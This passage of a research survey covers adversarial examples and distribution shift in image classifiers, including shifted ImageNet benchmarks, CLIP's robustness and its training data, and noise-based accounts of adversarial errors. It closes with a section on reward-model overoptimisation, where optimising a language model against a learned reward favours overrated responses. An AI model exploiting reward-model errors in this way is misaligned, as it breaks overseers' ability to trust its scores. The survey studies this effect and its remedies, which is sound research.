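The human figures are rough, and the 8% rests on only 12 judgements. People did about as badly with random noise, so the alterations were not unusually confusing to them. The network's perfect score does not show strict invariance, because the search kept adding evidence for the correct class in a form that people cannot read. An adversarially trained network was just as easy to attack this way. A detector based on the network's confidence flagged none of the images. A second detector, which compared the images' activations with those of ordinary images, flagged all of them at first but none once Borji included that comparison in the attack.

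### Perceptual manifolds

These examples raise the question of how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as the set of all images x for which

p(c | x) > 0.9

The sampling procedure starts with random noise, changes the pixels step by step to raise the probability of class c, and clips each value to the permitted range. It stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9.

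They then measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variance λ of the samples along each of their principal directions:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

This has the same form as the effective sample size. Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a dimension of 2, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4, because one direction dominates. The second measure compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^(−d). The second distance is more than 10% longer 83% of the time in two dimensions, but only 15% of the time in 20. This method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so its figures for networks are lower bounds.

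Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It has no fixed classes, so they used all images whose similarity to a given caption was at least 0.6.

| Images | Possible dimensions | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
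| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Larger photographs of one type of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP, given a caption for such a scene | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

CLIP's manifolds for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as those for a meaningful caption. Salvatore and colleagues call the difference in manifold dimension between networks and people "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that this misalignment causes adversarial examples, since a region that fills most of the space passes close to every image.

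### From dimension to distance

A toy calculation connects the two. If the manifold is an ellipsoid with d dimensions and a typical radius R, placed at random among images with D dimensions, the average squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each adds 1/6 on average, which is the average squared difference between two random values between 0 and 1. The second term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own d directions. For CIFAR-10 images and the radii that Salvatore and colleagues chose, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

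A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the size of the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. High dimension brings the manifold closer in this model, but not close enough to explain adversarial examples unless the radius is also larger.

As predicted, among 18 real CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had manifolds of lower dimension that lay farther from random noise. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dog and horse looked like those animals, and their participation ratios were only 80, 133 and 140. Most other samples looked like noise.

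### How far the evidence supports a cause

The correlation does not show that high dimension causes the vulnerability. None of the networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension, and a change in training could affect both dimension and robustness. Dimension and robustness also do not correspond closely. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for the standard network, still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class.

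The sampling method may account for part of the correlation. The search starts from noise and stops at the first confident image, so samples from an easily fooled network are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,060, the same as the figure for the standard network. That figure shows that nearly every noise image is close to a confident example of each class, but it may reveal little about the rest of the manifold. With a robust network, the search has to move farther and preserves less of the original noise, which would lower the measured dimension whatever the shape of the manifold.

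Strictly speaking, each of these manifolds has all 3,072 dimensions. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so any image above the threshold is surrounded by others that are too. The two measures describe how widely the samples spread, and another sampling method could give different values.

The thresholds also exclude many real photographs. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of 0.6 to 0.7, below the 0.9 threshold. Natural images have a CLIP similarity of about 0.3 to a simple caption, half the required value.

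The figure of 10 to 20 dimensions for human perception is also an estimate, and it is probably too low. Salvatore and colleagues measured natural photographs, but people also recognise cats in drawings, cartoons and noisy copies, so the set of images people would call cats is larger and more varied. Its dimension is unknown, but people would still not call static a cat, so a large difference from standard networks would remain.

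Salvatore and colleagues also argue that their result is relevant to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. They call adversarial examples a warm-up problem and suggest that ensuring good behaviour across all possible images and texts may be even harder. They argue by analogy, since their experiments measured only how networks classify images and match them to captions.

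## Benchmarks of accuracy on naturally shifted data

The most direct way to test a network on a new kind of picture is to collect such pictures, label them and count its errors. Most such benchmarks test classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

### A second ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to avoid any distribution shift. They built a new test set of 10,000 images, ImageNet-V2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new set, by about 10 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

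Chance cannot explain such a drop, because sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point either way. Researchers had also tuned their models on the original test images for years, which could have inflated the old scores. But in that case the later models, which had gone through the most tuning, should have gained little on new images. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The scores lay close to a straight line,

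new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

so each point gained on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models almost regained their original scores.

The images were harder for networks but apparently not for people. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets. The best network therefore lost more than ten points of accuracy because of a change in the collection process that was too subtle for its designers to avoid.

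### Larger shifts

Other test sets deliberately change the images. The last three in this table are from WILDS, a collection of distribution shifts from practical applications.

| Test set | Images |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage, at five strengths |
| ObjectNet | Everyday objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet |
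| ImageNet-A | 7,500 web photographs in 200 classes, all misclassified by one network |
| ImageNet-R | About 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions in 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 black-and-white sketches in all 1,000 classes |
| Camelyon17 | Patches of tissue, with or without tumour, from a hospital absent from training |
| iWildCam | Animals photographed by camera traps absent from training |
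| FMoW | Satellite images from later years than the training images, scored on the worst region |

ImageNet-C's designers corrupted images synthetically, without targeting any particular model. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs, but its designers chose ones that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so that network scores zero by construction. Taori and colleagues found that weaker networks also scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, while stronger ones gained at least eight points on ImageNet-A for every point gained on ImageNet. A test built from one model's mistakes is thus extremely hard at first but quickly becomes easier as models improve. Researchers still use both sets; for example, *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) evaluates its method on ImageNet-C, V2, A, R and Sketch.

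### Effective robustness

A model that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on shifted ones too. A higher score on a shifted set is therefore weak evidence that some technique has made the model resist shift. Taori and colleagues subtract the score that ordinary accuracy already predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set. β is a trend line fitted to models trained in the standard way, and ρ is the effective robustness of f.

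In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets. But if the shifted set were ImageNet-V2, the line found by Recht and colleagues would predict 68.6% for the first model and 79.7% for the second, so the first would have an effective robustness of +6.4 points and the second −3.7 points.

A technique can raise effective robustness (ρ) without being useful if it lowers ordinary accuracy more than accuracy on shifted data. One of the tests scored each model on the worst of about 20 neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but adversarial training lowered ResNet-50 networks' accuracy on it by an average of 8.5 points.

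Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 correlated weakly with resistance to synthetic corruptions (0.24) and had almost no correlation with resistance to adversarial attacks (−0.05). Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were uneven. One network trained with 300 million extra images from Google lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the trend. Another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Gains on ImageNet-R were much larger, up to 29.1 points.

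The number of training images alone did not seem to affect effective robustness, which stayed the same when models were trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, even though accuracy fell on both test sets.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to check how widely such trends hold. They plotted each accuracy as Φ⁻¹(accuracy), a scale on which 50% is as far from 84% as 84% is from 97.7%. On this scale, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among models on ImageNet-V2 and 98.4% on the satellite images. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example, fell on the same line as neural networks. Training for longer or on more examples from the same distribution only moved a model along the line.

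Theory had not predicted this regularity. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits how far the two error rates can differ, but models could fall anywhere within that limit. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites one proposed explanation, which is that the shifts are mild, so each picture is about as likely in one setting as in the other, and that a weaker model rarely gets right what a stronger one gets wrong.

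Where accuracy on shifted data rises linearly with ordinary test accuracy, the model with the best test score is also the best choice for the shifted data. This rule does not extend to adversarial attacks, because a network with high accuracy on clean inputs can have zero accuracy on adversarial ones.

### Where the line breaks

The linear fit was weaker on some shifts. For iWildCam, it accounted for 88% of the variation among networks pretrained on ImageNet and 54% among those trained from scratch. It failed on Camelyon17, where hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Miller and colleagues found that averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the scatter, though strongly altering the training images reduced it.

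Teney and colleagues found that higher accuracy on familiar data can even accompany lower accuracy on shifted data. They took ten networks of one design that had been trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, extra passes slightly raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. They then trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed each classifier to use different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the decline much more clearly.

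The decline disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models with ten passes, because differences between networks hid the trend within each. They also found inverse relations on four of five further datasets. In such cases, selecting models by ordinary accuracy, as many benchmarks recommend, would discard the models that do best on the shifted data. A shortcut can produce this pattern, since a model that relies on it more does better where the cue holds and worse where it fails.

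In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) deliberately reversed the positive relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region helped to predict the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive when networks stopped short of fitting the noise. In experiments on coloured digits, the relation was also positive at low noise and negative at high noise.

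They explain the reversal with a linear classifier. To fit a wrong label, the classifier must use features unrelated to the class, so it puts small weights on many of them. Suppose it has a weight of 0.01 on each of 500 irrelevant features and gives an image a score of 1, where any positive score is correct. A shift that moves every irrelevant feature by 0.3 against its weight lowers the score by 1.5 and makes the answer wrong. With 100 such features, the score would fall by only 0.3. A larger training set with the same noise rate contains more wrong labels, so the classifier uses more irrelevant features. In their simulations, more data therefore raised accuracy on ordinary data and lowered it on shifted data.

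Small effects add up here, as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account. But no one chooses a natural shift to fool the classifier, so Sanyal and colleagues have to assume in their theorem that the shift points against the weights on average. They argue that a slight tendency in that direction is enough when there are many irrelevant features.

Later studies give further reasons not to generalise from one test set. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models on pairs of shifted test sets, controlling for accuracy on unshifted data. Success on one set was sometimes associated with success on the other and sometimes with failure, and the relationship for the same pair could reverse between models. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that predict a model's accuracy on shifted data without using labels from it. The methods failed on groups created by a strong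 shortcut but worked fairly well on groups without one. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, examined properties of trained CIFAR-10 networks, such as how sharply the loss rises when the parameters change. Properties that predict the gap between training and clean test accuracy did not reliably predict the gap on corrupted images.

### Why CLIP left the line

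CLIP was the first network to show large effective robustness on many natural shifts. OpenAI trained it to match images with captions, using 400 million captioned images from the web. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match, so it can be tested on ImageNet without having trained on it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%, averaged over seven natural shifts. The paper's explanation is that a model cannot exploit patterns peculiar to ImageNet if it has never trained on it.

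CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes:

- **Size of the training set.** Earlier experiments had already shown that taking random subsets of a training set leaves effective robustness unchanged.
- **Captions in training.** Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. Networks trained on these images with the text followed the same trend as networks trained on them with class labels.
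- **Captions at test time.** Over a hundred variations in wording changed accuracy but gave no real gain in effective robustness.
- **The training loss.** CLIP's loss pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. Networks trained on ImageNet with similar losses gained little or nothing.
- **The training distribution.** On 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, CLIP reached 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted sets. A network that learned from the images alone, and then from labels found by searching the captions for class names, reached 35.7% and 18.8%. Both had more effective robustness than networks trained on ImageNet.

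The comparison on identical images is good evidence against captions as the cause, although the captioned networks were weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on the Flickr text. The case for the training distribution rests partly on ruling out other causes and leaves open which property of the distribution matters. The Flickr collection is more varied than ImageNet, but the effect could also arise simply because it is a different dataset. ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 are both shifted test sets for a network trained on the Flickr collection, while a network trained on ImageNet has an advantage on the ImageNet test set because it matches the training distribution.

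### Test-like images in the training data

A web collection used for training may also contain pictures like those in the benchmarks, which were meant to be unfamiliar to the model. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

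They then removed the advantage and retrained the model. For each test picture, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the test picture. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of small CLIP models of one design. The LAION versions use a deduplicated copy of the collection.

| Training data | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | A | R | Sketch |
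|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 63.4 | 56.0 | 44.1 | 31.4 | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| LAION, 200 million pairs | 62.1 | 54.2 | 44.8 | 21.7 | 72.6 | 48.6 |
| LAION plus ImageNet | 68.7 | 59.7 | 44.0 | 23.3 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| The same without 12.4 million test-like images | 68.1 | 58.6 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67.9 | 44.1 |

Deleting the training images that resembled test images lowered CLIP's accuracy by about six points on sketches and five on renditions, and by little on the other test sets. When only the images similar to ImageNet-Sketch were deleted, accuracy on sketches was 44.8%, compared with the roughly 14% predicted by the trend for networks trained on ImageNet. Training images that closely resemble test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

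The second and third rows also show the advantage of training on data from a benchmark's own distribution. Adding ImageNet's training images raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 5.5 on ImageNet-V2, but barely changed accuracy on ObjectNet. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 nevertheless fell from 5.4 to 3.7 points, measured against the line fitted by Recht and colleagues. Part of CLIP's effective robustness therefore comes from its lower accuracy on ImageNet itself.

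Removing near-copies of the test sketches still left millions of other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the collection, about 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They still made up at least 6.4% of the set from the 2023 study after its test-like images were deleted. CLIP models trained only on the 57 million images that the classifiers marked as natural did noticeably worse on renditions, and the researchers concluded that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalising to new styles.

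The two studies are compatible. A model benefits from having seen sketches, even if none is almost identical to the sketched dog in the test. It may combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketched dog, a possibility that the 2023 study left open. Both results support the view of Fang and colleagues that the data matter most, and they point more specifically to variety, since a varied collection covers more of the test distributions. Exposure to renditions does not explain CLIP's smaller advantage on ImageNet-V2, which contains ordinary photographs. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also suggests that overlap may account for part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts, and reports that CLIP was not robust to synthetic ones.

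### Tests for models trained on the web

Whether a picture is out of distribution depends on the training data as well as the picture. Blurred and noisy photographs were unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet, but they are common on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built *LAION-C*, a replacement for ImageNet-C, from six distortions that they expected to be rare even in web collections. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another redraws it as short bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with small patches from other images. Each distortion has five strengths, and networks must sort the pictures into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat or chair.

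Li and colleagues offer three reasons to think the images in LAION-C are unfamiliar. They easily found web images resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Models did much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, LAION-C was also farther from LAION than ImageNet-C was, at about 70 compared with 40. The drop in accuracy is the weakest evidence, because a distortion can also make images harder to classify by destroying information. But when Li and colleagues trained a network on the distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so most images still contained enough information to identify the class.

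| Model or observer | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|
| EVA, the best vision model tested | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| Large CLIP model, further trained on ImageNet | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not tested | 50.2% |
| Best participants | not tested | 55.2% |
| Average participant | not tested | 47.0% |

EVA was 8.6 points ahead of the ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 47.6 points ahead on LAION-C. Models trained on large collections therefore seem to have gained more than exposure to the old corruptions. But Li and colleagues suspect that shortcuts explain some of these models' success. At the highest strength, the small patches cover about 92% of the object on average, and some models still identify it, probably from what remains of the background. The best models were more accurate than the human participants, though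 they often made different mistakes.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models that accept text and images, date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the newest systems. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested several models that combine images and text on ImageNet-A, pictures containing misleading text, and images generated from descriptions chosen to cause errors. CLIP's accuracy fell sharply on these images, and a version of CLIP meant to be more robust did worse than the standard one. SigLIP2, a more recent model also trained on images and captions, was the most robust overall.

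The studies of CLIP were possible because researchers could search LAION, delete parts of it and retrain. The developers of most leading multimodal models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell which test images are out of distribution, calculate importance weights or check for near-copies. A high score on sketches could mean that the model was trained on many sketches, or that it can recognise objects in a style absent from its training data. The difference hardly matters to someone who will use the model on sketches, but it matters for other unfamiliar kinds of picture, because coverage of one style provides no assurance about another. A test set can also lose its novelty once it is on the web, because later models may train on it. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C.

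## Tests of whether the two failures share a cause

An adversarial attack searches for inputs that a network misclassifies, while a natural-shift benchmark measures the network's error rate on images chosen without such a search. The two kinds of error may have the same cause, with adversarial examples being the worst case of covariate shift. If so, a network's error rate on shifted images should indicate how close its adversarial examples are to the original images. Adversarial examples should also lie outside the training distribution, and a remedy for one failure should help with the other.

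### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the two failures are closely connected. They study the shift produced by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ independently to every pixel value. They compare a network's error rate on noisy copies of an image with the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified input.

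Suppose the boundary between correct and wrong answers is flat. As in randomized smoothing, the share μ of noisy copies that the network misclassifies then determines the distance to the nearest error, however many pixels there are:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise in all n pixel values adds up to a typical length of σ√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, this length is about 38.8, so a typical noisy copy is 167 times as far from the clean image as the nearest error is. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly, alters each value by about 0.15 of a brightness step, while the noise typically alters it by about 25. A low error rate under visible noise is therefore enough to produce adversarial examples whose changes are invisible.

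To test this on real networks, Ford and colleagues found, for each test image, the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance from the image to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction for most images. Several defences that had only hidden the gradient, such as JPEG compression and random resizing, also failed to improve accuracy under noise, as the argument implies.

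The prediction can be far off for a single image. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the copies of a panda picture with added noise of σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. That error rate predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack targeting any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the distance predicted from one class's error rate can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error.

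### When the boundary is not flat

For a boundary of any other shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality still bounds the distance to the nearest error, but for a typical noisy copy instead of the original. If 1% of the copies at σ = 0.1 are errors, at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

An original image can be much farther from an error than its noisy copies are. Suppose a network misclassifies every version of a CIFAR-sized image that is more than 5.71 from the original in Euclidean distance, and no others. It then misclassifies about 1% of copies with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, and a typical copy is only 0.17 from an error. An attacker who starts from the original has to change it by more than 5.71.

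Ford and colleagues found an exception in the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. It resists small changes, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under "pepper" noise, which corrupts random pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to round pixel values towards black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

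The argument also takes the errors under noise as given without explaining why networks make them, and noise is only one kind of shift.

### Errors inside the training distribution

If adversarial examples were only a result of unfamiliar inputs, a search confined to the training distribution would find none. Gilmer and colleagues had already found some within the distribution of their artificial spheres. The test is difficult for photographs because nobody knows their exact distribution. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, avoided this problem by rendering about half a million images of three-dimensional models in 11 classes. Ten numbers describe the camera in each scene, and another 11 describe each of the scene's one to four lights. The program drew these numbers from known ranges and gave every object the same material and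 background, so that a network could not use either to identify the class.

An evolutionary search started from a correctly classified image and tried nearby camera or light settings within the permitted ranges. For a ResNet18 network, it found an error for 71% of images by changing the camera, with an average change of 1.83% of the range. Changing the lights worked for 42% of images, with an average change of 6.52%. The search succeeded more often on a vision transformer, a different type of network, finding errors for 85% of images with camera changes and 65% with light changes.

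The high success rates are less surprising than they would be for an accurate network. On fresh images from the training distribution, the ResNet18 was right about 75% of the time and the transformer 58%. If a quarter of all settings caused errors and the errors were scattered at random, 16 tries would find at least one 99% of the time.

Madan and colleagues also tested networks with more than 99% accuracy, on a simpler task. Every coordinate of an input lay between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. The search still found errors near almost every correctly classified point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the number of examples needed for robustness almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million examples were not enough. They conclude that adversarial examples arise because most points in high dimensions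 lie close to a true class boundary. In this task, however, the points lie close to the edge of their own class's range, but a wide gap separates them from the other class.

These results refute the claim that networks fail only outside their training distribution. But a probable input can still be unlike any training example. Twenty-one numbers describe a scene with one light. Splitting the range of each number in half gives about 2.1 million combinations, more than four times the number of training images. Finite training data therefore leave gaps both inside and outside the distribution, and a search can find errors in both.

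### Adversarial training and corrupted images

If the failures share a cause, adversarial training should also improve accuracy on shifted images. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that it raises accuracy for some corruptions and lowers it for others. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five strengths of each corruption. AutoAugment trains on images altered by varied transformations, here excluding the brightness and contrast changes that the benchmark also uses.

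| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Average over all corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

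Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with fine detail in the high frequencies and broad areas of light and dark in the low ones. Noise and blur mostly affect the high frequencies, relative to natural images, while fog and changes in contrast mostly affect the low ones. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail, so it helps against noise and blur but leaves the network more dependent on the broad patterns that fog alters.

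Ordinary networks use fine detail. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures containing only high frequencies reached 50% accuracy, although people could barely see anything in the pictures. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features. But adversarial examples can also involve low frequencies. Attacks on an adversarially trained network mainly changed the low frequencies, and the ordinary network was sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies.

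Frequency also fails to predict some results. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Training on noise that matches a shift's average frequencies is evidently not enough to prepare a network for that shift.

### Adversarial training and natural shifts

The benefits are narrower still on natural shifts. In the benchmarks, resistance to attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models lose an average of 8.5 points in clean accuracy. By the trend that Recht and colleagues found, they would also lose about 9 points on ImageNet-V2.

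ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, is an exception. Taori and colleagues report that one adversarially trained network, which also removes noise from its internal activations, scored 22.7 points above the trend there. It was 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than the same model without these measures. Renditions often keep an object's outline but change its fine texture, so a network that relies less on texture might do better on them. Resistance to attacks also correlated more with consistent answers across neighbouring video frames than with the other natural shifts. Neighbouring frames differ only slightly, so this is the natural shift most like an attack limited to small changes.

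### Robust accuracy on shifted images

Shift also weakens the protection that adversarial training gives. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 models on familiar images and on shifted ones, which included natural shifts and artificial corruptions. Under shift, robust accuracy fell on average by 18 points on CIFAR-10 at the usual L-infinity budget and by 27 points on ImageNet.

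The table compares four CIFAR-10 models. CARD-Deck and PLAT were among the leading methods on RobustBench's separate leaderboard for corrupted images.

| Model | Clean accuracy, familiar images | Clean accuracy, shifted images | Robust accuracy, familiar images | Robust accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust model on familiar images | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| Basic adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
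| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

CARD-Deck and PLAT handle shifted images best but have almost no resistance to adversarial attack. This is consistent with the argument from noise, although it seems to count against a common cause. A network with a flat decision boundary would have to misclassify fewer than 3 in 10 million noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1 for the boundary to lie beyond the usual L2 budget of 0.5. A method can therefore greatly reduce the average error rate under shift and still leave an adversarial example near every image.

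Models with higher robust accuracy on familiar images usually had higher robust accuracy on shifted ones too, and the relation was nearly linear for most shifts. Li and colleagues extended these lines and estimated that a model with 100% robust accuracy on familiar images would reach only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. For fog on ImageNet, a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on familiar images corresponded to a gain of only about one point on foggy ones. These estimates are rough because they depend on the trends continuing far beyond any existing model.

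Attacks not used in training caused similar problems. Robustness to the L-infinity attacks used in training had almost no correlation with robustness to attacks that slightly bend the image. Adversarial training therefore has its own distribution shift, from the attacks used in training to those encountered in deployment.

### Searching for high scores from a reward model

The two failures occur together when a program searches for inputs that a network scores highly. Developers of language models often ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a reward model to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This moves the responses away from those in the reward model's training data, as in covariate shift, and favours responses that the reward model scores too highly, as in an attack. This can happen without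 anyone intending to fool the reward model, and the new responses don't have to resemble the old ones.

Suppose a reward model overrates 1% of responses and scores all of them above the rest. A randomly chosen response has a 1% chance of being overrated. If a program generates 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps an overrated one is 63%. With 1,000 responses, the chance is more than 99.99%.

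Gao and colleagues measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so a fixed "gold-standard" reward model took the place of people. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimised responses against those models, and checked the results with the gold-standard one. Its score first rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and when a program simply picked the best of n responses. For reinforcement learning, the curve is

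R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the gain in the true score and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original distributions of responses. The constants α and β depend on such things as the size of the reward model and its training set. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, and is back to zero when d is about 7.4. Beyond that point, the responses are worse than before the optimisation began.

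Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model, and that the same formula fits their results well.

The usual remedy is to limit the divergence, much as a perturbation budget limits an attacker. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this limit K should depend on the number of comparisons M. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. They proved that the average gain is at most

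σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. With σ = 1, raising pM from 1,000 to a million increases the limit set by the data only from about 3.9 to 5.4. Allowing a divergence much larger than ln(pM) therefore adds little or no gain and risks over-optimisation.

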